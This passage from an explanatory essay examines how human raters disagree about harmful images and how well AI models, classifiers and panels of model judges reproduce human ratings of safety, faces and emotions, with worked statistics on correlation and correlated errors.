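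The experts also seemed to miss a lot of bias, though the selection of the DIVE images exaggerates how much. They called only 24% of these images unsafe, and Rastogi and colleagues suggest that current evaluations have blind spots. The experts had called 53% of the full collection unsafe, but Rastogi and colleagues gave priority to images that most experts had passed despite the submitter's objection.

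Two automatic classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2, flagged 34% and 25% of the images. The experts and both classifiers all passed 307 of the 450 bias images, and all three flagged only 16. Part of the reason is that ShieldGemma 2, as *Going PLACES* (2026) describes it, by default scores violence, sexual content and dangerous content, and has no category for stereotypes. A classifier with no category for a harm will miss it whoever supplied the training labels. In that study, ShieldGemma 2 passed 55.5% of the images that participants in the Global South had identified as harmful.

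General-purpose AI models can also judge safety, and developers can tell them to answer as a member of a particular group. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small Gemma model. Its correlation with human scores was about 0.02 without a demographic profile in the prompt and 0.23 with one. But only the prompt with a profile explained that 0 meant safe and 4 very unsafe, and that explanation alone could account for the improvement.

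Evidence from text suggests that such profiles can make models match minority raters less well. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared 23 models with people who had rated how polite, intimate or offensive various texts were. Without a profile, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. Adding a profile moved their answers closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness. A developer who used profiles to stand in for missing minority raters could therefore estimate their views less accurately than with no profile.

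### Confident disagreement

A small study of how image generators portray disabled people gives some reason to doubt that developers can settle disputes among raters by giving more weight to those who are sure of their answers. In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) showed three raters 60 pairs of generated images and asked them which image in each pair had the more negative mood, and how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 5.

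The three raters were unanimous on 55% of pairs when choosing between two generators' images of people with mental disorders, with a kappa of 0.27. Raters who disagreed with the majority had an average confidence of 3.9, compared with 4.2 for those who agreed. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 14 dissenting answers, the study could easily have missed a real link between confidence and agreement. It does show that a dissenting rater can be quite sure. When the researchers repeated a few pairs, the raters gave the same answer eight times out of nine, which also suggests that they were not guessing.

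Agreement was higher when raters compared images of mental disorders with images of physical or sensory disabilities. For one generator, they were unanimous on 15 of 16 pairs, nearly always judging the image of the mental disorder more negative. Kappa was only 0.48, because almost every answer was the same. The raters were not disabled, and Tian and colleagues acknowledge that disabled people might judge the portrayals differently.

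### Whose judgment should decide

When raters disagree, a developer still has to choose a rule for combining their ratings. Majority rule counts every rater equally, is easy to explain and stops a few unusual opinions from deciding what everyone may see, but its results depend on who is in the pool. If group A in the example supplied 30 of the 40 raters, it would win all four disputed votes. A pool that mirrors the population does not solve this, because a small group would still lose whenever it disagreed with the rest, even about images of its own members. DIVE's equal groups avoid that imbalance, but giving a small ethnic group as much weight as a large one is also a choice.

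Another rule is to block an image if any group finds it harmful. This makes sense if showing a harmful image is much worse than withholding a harmless one, but the rule blocks more harmless images as groups are added. If each group wrongly flags 5% of harmless images, independently of the others, the rule blocks 23% of them with five groups and 79% with 30. It could also remove ordinary pictures of the people it is meant to protect. The DIVE prompts include "lesbians at the club" and "Mexican men", and a filter that learned to refuse such subjects would make those groups harder to depict.

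Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue for giving special weight to the people an item targets, because they bear the harm and probably know most about it. Their system for offensive text first predicts which group a statement targets, then predicts how members of that group would rate it. Its error in predicting their average rating was 22% lower than that of a model that ignored who the raters were. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) also accounts for both the rater's group and the targeted group. The argument for giving targeted people more weight is strongest for stereotypes, and it offers little help with a picture of a tornado or a road accident, which targets nobody, or with an image that targets two groups who disagree.

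Separate settings would let users choose their own level of protection. This suits harm to the viewer, since someone who dislikes gore can avoid it without imposing that preference on others. It fails when the harm falls on someone other than the user, because a person who wants to make demeaning pictures of a minority will pick the loosest setting. Following the distinction between DIVE's two questions, developers could leave personal distress to the user and keep a common standard for harm to others, on which the groups' average scores were closer.

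One objection to every rule that relies on groups is that the groups are mixed. DIVE's "East Asian" category includes people from the Middle East, and its "South Asian" category includes Southeast Asians. East Asian raters aged 44 or over agreed less with one another than with everyone else, so it makes little sense to say they share a view. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement in language data, warns against inferring an individual's judgment from group membership. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) tested such inferences on text and found that knowing new raters' demographics barely improved predictions of their answers.

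Fleisig and colleagues got better predictions by using raters' demographics, but answers to questions about raters' experiences online worked just as well. More than 90% of the combined demographic and survey profiles in their data were unique to one rater, so the model may partly have learned to recognise individuals.

The objection is strong against software meant to predict what a young Black woman will find harmful, but much weaker against recruiting a balanced pool of raters. Group averages can differ even if the members of each group disagree widely, and a panel of five White men would still, on average, give lower harm scores than a mixed panel.

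## AI models as raters of faces and feelings

Recruiting a balanced panel of raters is slow and expensive, so many developers use ratings from an AI model instead. *EditScore* was trained on GPT-4.1's scores, and *Pref-GRPO* tuned an image generator on an AI judge's comparisons. Studies of faces and emotional pictures show how closely such ratings match people's. Comparing a model with one person at a time makes the match look more impressive than it is.

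### Four chatbots and 102 faces

In *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*, Grandas and colleagues gave 102 photographs that about 2,500 people had already rated for a public collection to four commercial models: GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.20. The scale ran from 1 ("much less attractive than average") to 7 ("much more attractive than average"). The models' makers have since released newer ones.

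All five authors work for Qoves, a company that sells personalised beauty advice, and four of them own shares in it. A finding that ordinary chatbots judge faces badly could help the company. But the human ratings came from elsewhere, the researchers registered their plan in advance, and the main correlations are arithmetically consistent with one another.

| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
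|---|---|
| Two people | 0.35 |
| One person and the average of the others | 0.59 |
| Claude, GPT or Gemini and one person | 0.43–0.46 |
| Claude, GPT or Gemini and the average of all people | 0.74–0.76 |
| Grok and one person | 0.33 |
| Grok and the average of all people | 0.58 |
| Two models | 0.69–0.86 |

The models ranked the faces much as people did but gave them far higher scores, averaging 4.71 compared with 3.02 from people. None of the models gave any face a 1. A developer who kept only faces rated 4 or higher would reject the typical face using the human ratings but accept it using the models' ratings.

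A constant difference between models and people is easy to correct with a small sample of human ratings, but some of the differences depended on the face. People rated men's faces 0.65 points lower than women's, after allowing for age and ethnicity, while the models' gap was 0.1 to 0.2 points. Compared with people, all four models also rated Black faces more favourably relative to white ones, though the collection has only 13 Black faces. Grandas and colleagues speculate that companies train their models to avoid unflattering answers on sensitive subjects. Such training might be welcome in a chatbot, but it would make the model worse at predicting people's ratings.

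### Why a model can "agree with people more than people do"

Three of the models matched individual people's ratings better than people matched one another's, and matched the average rating better than a typical person did. Both results follow from the models' correlation of about 0.75 with that average.

An average over thousands of raters contains almost no noise, so one person's expected correlation with it is the square root of the correlation between two people: √0.35, or 0.59. If a model's errors are unrelated to a person's personal taste and mistakes, its correlation with that person should be 0.59 times its correlation with the average. For the three better models this gives 0.59 × 0.75, or about 0.44, which is in the middle of the observed range. For Grok it gives 0.59 × 0.58, or 0.34, close to the observed 0.33.

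A model therefore exceeds the human figure of 0.35 whenever its correlation with the average is above 0.35/0.59, or 0.59. This is the same threshold as in the other comparison, and Grok narrowly missed it in both. Any predictor that correlates well enough with the average will "agree with people more than people do", even if it has no information about any individual's taste. The linear regression from Tel Aviv outperformed single raters in this way in 2006.

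A more useful measure of a model is how many people's ratings must be averaged to match its performance. With a correlation of 0.35 between raters, the average of two people would correlate with everyone's average at 0.72, and the average of three at 0.79. The better models each correlated with everyone's average at 0.75, about as well as a panel of two or three people.

### What repeated runs average away

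A chatbot can give the same photograph a 4 on one occasion and a 5 on the next, because it chooses its answers partly at random. Grandas and colleagues therefore ran each model several times and averaged its scores. To decide how many runs they needed, they measured how well single runs agreed and solved the Spearman–Brown formula for the number of runs, k:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

Here r is the reliability of one run and R is the target reliability, 0.95. Grok's single-run reliability was 0.32, so k = (0.95 × 0.68)/(0.32 × 0.05) = 40.4, rounded up to 41 runs. Gemini, at 0.70, needed nine. Claude and GPT, at 0.79, needed six each.

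A reliability of 0.79 is about what Kramer's students achieved when they rated attractiveness twice in one sitting, so the better models were not much more consistent than people. The models' advantage is that a developer can rerun them at little cost, without their earlier ratings affecting the new ones.

Averaging also favored the models, as the researchers acknowledge, because their ratings were averaged over repeated runs while each person rated each face only once. A rough correction using the researchers' reliability figures suggests that a single run would correlate with the human average at about 0.68 for Claude or GPT, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.34 for Grok. The figure for a typical person was 0.59, so averaging explains much of Grok's result but not the success of the other three.

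However, 41 runs of Grok still count as one rater, because averaging them reduces random variation but keeps the model's stable preferences, including any that people don't share.

### Predicting what viewers feel

Models may do better or worse on questions other than attractiveness. Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Affect Analysis*, asked vision-language models how strongly a picture would evoke various feelings in an average person. They compared the answers with people's ratings of their own feelings after viewing the pictures. In this test, seven models each rated every picture 50 times for each feeling.

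Google's Gemini 3 Flash performed best. The researchers compared its correlations with a "human ceiling", the correlation between the average ratings of two halves of the raters. As with the models of first impressions, that figure is lower than the true noise ceiling, so the last column of the table uses the corrected ceiling.

| Pictures | Feeling | Correlation between half-groups | Gemini 3 Flash | Share of half-group figure | Share of noise ceiling |
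|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | Joy | 0.97 | 0.95 | 98% | 96% |
| AI-generated | Disgust | 0.98 | 0.96 | 98% | 96% |
| AI-generated | Arousal | 0.69 | 0.39 | 56% | 43% |
| Older photographs | Happiness | 0.96 | 0.87 | 90% | 88% |
| Older photographs | Disgust | 0.97 | 0.86 | 89% | 87% |
| Older photographs | Arousal | 0.85 | 0.58 | 68% | 61% |

On the generated pictures, the model also reached 98% of the half-group figure for sadness and 98% to 99% for *valence* (how positive or negative a feeling is). On the older photographs, it reached about 90%. Nowicki and colleagues suggest that the generated pictures are clearer examples of the emotions they were meant to evoke.

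*Arousal* is how stirred up or calm a viewer feels. The raters were inconsistent about it, but this explains only part of Gemini 3 Flash's poor result. Averages over all the raters are reliable enough that a perfect model could have reached a correlation of 0.90 on the generated pictures, but the model reached only 0.39. The researchers conclude that the weakness is real, and the corrected ceiling of 0.90 strengthens their case.

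Even so, the model probably predicted average arousal better than one person would. With about 30 people in each half, a correlation of 0.69 between the two halves' average ratings implies that two people's ratings correlate at only about 0.07. One person's ratings would then correlate with the average at roughly 0.26. A model can therefore be far below the ceiling and still predict the average better than an individual does, and this is easiest where people agree least.

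The models also tended to overestimate how strongly people would react, much as the chatbots overrated faces. A psychologist could use the models to find pictures likely to evoke disgust, but would still need people to measure how much disgust each one evokes. Nowicki and colleagues likewise recommend the models for preselecting pictures, not for replacing human ratings.

### When a model can stand in for a panel

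Automated raters are most useful when a developer wants a rough ranking of many images by average opinion. Grandas and colleagues collected all their ratings with 6,324 requests and didn't have to recruit people or check for careless clicking. A model whose ratings are as informative as those of two or three people per image can be a practical choice for such a ranking.

A model's agreement with human raters can also stay steady when its instructions are reworded. Nowicki and colleagues reworded their instructions in 13 ways for two downloadable models, and the average correlation with human ratings never varied by more than 0.027. Commercial models are harder to rely on because companies change them. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to judge 88 of the study's 1,676 pictures, mostly sexual or gory ones, so a dataset labelled with it would have lost some of its most intense images. The newer Gemini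 models refused none.

Running a model repeatedly cannot capture the private tastes of individual people. Fifty runs produce a spread of answers, but the spread comes from random sampling within one model rather than from 50 people with different histories. The spread may resemble human disagreement for some images, but a developer would have to check this before using it as a soft label.

Nowicki and colleagues tested whether telling two models who the rater was improved their predictions, and found small and inconsistent effects. Giving the models only the rater's age, gender and country generally made the predictions worse. The experiment was small, but it fits the results for text, where demographic profiles moved models' answers further from those of minority raters.

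### The typical picture and the correct one

An automated rater can also be wrong where people largely agree. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, built ProtoBias to test whether AI judges favour typical-looking pictures over correct ones. In one example, the picture should contain an animal beside a pond and a single small branch behind it. The correct version shows a cockroach and one branch. The other shows a cat, a more typical animal, but the branch is wrong. A judge passes if it scores the cockroach picture higher.

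ProtoBias contains 45,400 such pairs. Six people judged a sample of 900, and the table shows how often the majority of them and several AI judges chose the correct picture.

| Judge | Animals | Objects | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 54% | 51% |
| ImageReward | 52% | 62% | 48% |
| Human Preference Score v2 | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| PickScore | 32% | 31% | 34% |

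Random guessing would be right about half the time. PickScore was right about a third of the time, so it must have favored the typical picture. GPT-5's results are harder to interpret, because Roy and colleagues counted equal scores as failures, and a chatbot that scores in round numbers may produce many ties. Whether it scored the pictures equally or favored the wrong one, GPT-5 failed to make a distinction that people usually made.

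The reward models in the table depart far from human judgment even though they learned from human choices. In ordinary preference data, the picture that follows the prompt probably tends to look typical as well, so raters' choices fit both "prefer the correct picture" and "prefer the typical picture". Photographs of smiling people similarly fitted both of the rules in Yudkowsky's example.

Roy and colleagues in effect tested this by training a model on pairs that separate the two rules. The model chose correctly on 91% to 98% of new pairs. They do not recommend it as a general judge, because it may have learned little beyond this kind of test.

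### Why agreement among models counts for less

Developers often respond to the faults of one AI judge by adding more judges. This works well if the judges make different mistakes, but the four chatbots that rated faces did not. If Claude, GPT and Gemini each correlated with the human average at 0.75 and their errors were independent, they would correlate with one another at 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.56. The lowest correlation between any two of the four models was 0.69. The models must therefore depart from human opinion in some of the same ways, and their leniency towards men's faces is a likely example.

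The effect on a panel is easy to calculate. Suppose each of k raters correlates with the human average at c, and any two of them correlate at m. The average of their ratings then correlates with the human average at

c × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)m))

The table uses c = 0.75 and m = 0.80 for models, which is within the range Grandas and colleagues found. It uses c = 0.59 and m = 0.35 for people.

| Size of panel | Models | People |
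|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Unlimited | 0.84 | 1.00 |

One model scores higher than one person, but ten people score much higher than any number of models. The people reach 1.00 because the target is their own average, so this comparison doesn't measure errors that most people share.

Models also make correlated errors on questions with reference answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, and counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people who had answered the same question. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes their nine votes equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1/0.39, or about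 2.6.

The nine models were wrong on 9.1% of the questions on which they all agreed. Kohli calculates that independent judges of the same accuracy would be wrong on about 0.02%. A developer who accepts unanimous AI votes as correct would therefore accept hundreds of times as many errors as if the models erred independently. The Dawid–Skene method, which assumes independent errors, was 70.7% accurate, compared with 72.0% for majority voting.

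People's answers are not independent either, because some questions mislead many people. Kohli estimates that ten people's answers are worth four to six independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models' answers. The estimate is approximate because Kohli drew answers at random from the pool of 100 instead of following particular individuals.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, asked how well a panel of models reproduces the split in people's answers, which developers need for soft labels. On the same three sets of language questions, 32 models did about as well as two to four people. They estimate that even an unlimited panel of similar models would do no better than four people.

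The numbers are similar for tasks with images. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 vision-language models on questions about pictures and found that together they amounted to 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, correlated errors made the majority wrong even though the best model was right. Unlike questions about beauty, these questions have correct answers, so the exact numbers may not apply to matters of taste.

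Choosing models from different companies does not reliably fix this. Bugaud found that models in the same family share errors, and that voting first within each family recovered some of the lost answers. But in Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models from different developers, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to have more similar errors, so choosing more accurate judges may not make a panel more independent.

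Adding a few human ratings can raise agreement with the human average beyond what adding more models can achieve. In the example with faces, three models reach a correlation of 0.81 with the human average. Adding one person's ratings, with the best weighting, raises it to 0.84, as much as adding an unlimited number of similar models would.
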